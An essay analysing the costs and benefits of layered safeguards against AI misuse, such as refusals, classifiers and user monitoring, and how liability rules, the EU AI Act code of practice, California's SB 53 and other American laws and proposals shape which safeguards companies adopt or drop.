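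The model doesn't work when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them. It could choose a $5 million keyword filter that stops nobody over $40 million of monitoring if critics can see only the filter. Redwood thinks this situation is plausibly the more important one. It advises people who want safer AI to consider how easily they can explain a measure, who will support it and whether outsiders can verify it, as well as what it costs the developer.

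This advice is useful, but a campaign for verifiable safeguards would tend to favor classifiers over monitoring, even in a case like the example, where monitoring might be more cost-effective. This is because outsiders can attack a classifier with an ordinary account but can see little of how a company investigates its users.

### Harm that falls on other people

A customer blocked by a false alarm may cancel a subscription this month. The victims of an attack are mostly strangers to the company, and the attack may never happen. So a company that cares only about profit will give false alarms too much weight relative to attacks.

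This appraisal assumes that the company loses 30 cents for every dollar that false alarms cost its users, through canceled subscriptions, and 2 cents for every dollar of harm from an attack, through lawsuits and lost sales. The classifier then costs the company about $55 million a year and saves it $8 million. The company would therefore leave the classifier out, although society as a whole would be $222.5 million better off with it. The company would have a financial reason to include the classifier only if it bore at least 13.5 cents of each dollar of harm.

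Real companies aren't quite this selfish. Their staff and founders often care about catastrophes, and a company whose model helped cause one might not survive the scandal. But a company can't count on its rivals to be equally careful, and any customer it annoys can switch to one of them.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is the textbook remedy. If the company had to pay for all the harm from an attack, installing the classifier would save it $405 million, so it would do so. In practice, few companies could pay $100 billion, and victims would have to show how much the model had contributed. Full liability could also make a company too strict. If a tighter setting prevented $5 million more harm but cost users $10 million, it would be a bad idea overall, but the company would still choose it because it would save $5 million and lose only $3 million.

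A negligence rule reduces that problem, because the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. This test is very close to the net-benefit formula if the court counts users' losses as part of the burden.

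American states have mostly taken a different approach. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious safety bill, in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Liability still has supporters in Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

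### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that offer the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must keep "systemic" risks, including those from weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, at an acceptable level. Each company defines and justifies its own acceptable level, and must add a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards.

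The code lets companies choose their safeguards but requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples include refusal training, filters on requests and replies, and access limited to vetted users. The more a company's case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. In the example, that comparison would show the $905 million that refusals and the classifier prevent together, but not how much would be lost by removing either one.

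The code, citing the AI Act, calls for a company's efforts to be proportionate to the risk, so a company must do more when the danger is greater. But it has no rule for stopping when the downsides of another layer would outweigh the harm it prevents, and companies have no duty to count false alarms. The closest provision is a recital in the code's preamble that encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle where the science is too poor for a full assessment, which would tend to favor extra layers.

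A limit on risk can also lead a company to choose a different stack than a cost-benefit test would. Suppose the company will not accept a yearly chance of disaster above 0.1 percent. Refusals and monitoring were the cheapest choice overall, but they leave the chance at 0.2 percent, which is over the limit. Refusals and the classifier bring it down to 0.095 percent. Because that meets the limit, the limit gives the company no reason to add monitoring as well, even if monitoring would save more than it costs.

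Redwood Research argues that a firm legal cap on risk would make companies trade safety against usefulness efficiently, because they would look for the way to stay under it that gave up the least usefulness. But it doubts that governments will impose a cap that works. It expects the true risk of an AI takeover to be far higher than any regulator would knowingly accept, so companies could appear to meet the cap only by submitting inaccurate risk assessments. A cap on misuse risk would have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the chance of an attack is the input that a company can most easily understate.

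### What American rules require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the model for most American law on the subject. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

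A California Legislature analysis of the bill notes that it sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A developer could promise strong or weak classifiers. The law mentions proportionality only in its opening findings, which say that safety will partly depend on developers taking care proportional to the foreseeable risks but don't require them to do so.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is far less than the $55 million that the example's classifier costs the company, or the $182.5 million it costs users. The law probably works more by embarrassment than by fines, because critics can easily attack a company that breaks a published promise.

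The California law also settles a question about displacement. It excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a similar AI model. A company can therefore cite a textbook to show that an answer added no risk, but it can't cite a rival's chatbot. Otherwise, the companies behind two equally dangerous models could each use the other's model as an excuse.

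The European code treats displacement differently. It exempts a company from its rules on protecting a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. The code has no matching exemption for refusals and classifiers.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. New York's law, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside testing but dropped it, while Illinois requires it. The Illinois law could therefore do the most to improve an appraisal like this one, if evaluators measure how much each layer adds and not just whether the company followed its own plan.

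*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular classifier into law, but a less convincing reason to let companies leave out their miss rates and false alarms, which are useful whatever the technology.

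There is no comparable federal law. According to CSIS, an order in June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described Senate talks on a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block the release of some models and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

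A duty to take reasonable steps leaves more room for a cost-benefit test than any of the other rules and proposals, because a company could argue that another layer would be unreasonable. The argument's success would depend on the duty's wording, and the senators had not published any. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

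### Why layers accumulate

As with airport security, a company needs only a plausible story to add a safeguard, but whoever removes one risks being blamed for the next attack. Removing it would save thousands of users a minute now and then, but few of them will ever write to a regulator.

The rules make this imbalance worse, though for good reasons. Under the European Commission's code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must complete a full reassessment before releasing the change. This would presumably apply to dropping a classifier that the safety case relies on, but not to adding one. The code also often requires companies to adopt at least the state of the art. So once the leading companies all run a certain layer, another company may find it hard to leave out, even if it adds little to that company's own stack.

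In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This applies to adding safeguards as well as removing them, but an addition is much easier to justify.

Removing a layer should be somewhat difficult, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to drop the layers that annoy its customers most, including good ones. Removal should depend on evidence. The California Legislature already requires a framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update, so a company could state there what result would lead it to drop a layer. The company in the example could announce that it will end monitoring if planted accounts show a catch rate below 42 percent two years in a row. It would then have an agreed reason to act on a bad result, and no single manager would have to take the blame for the decision.
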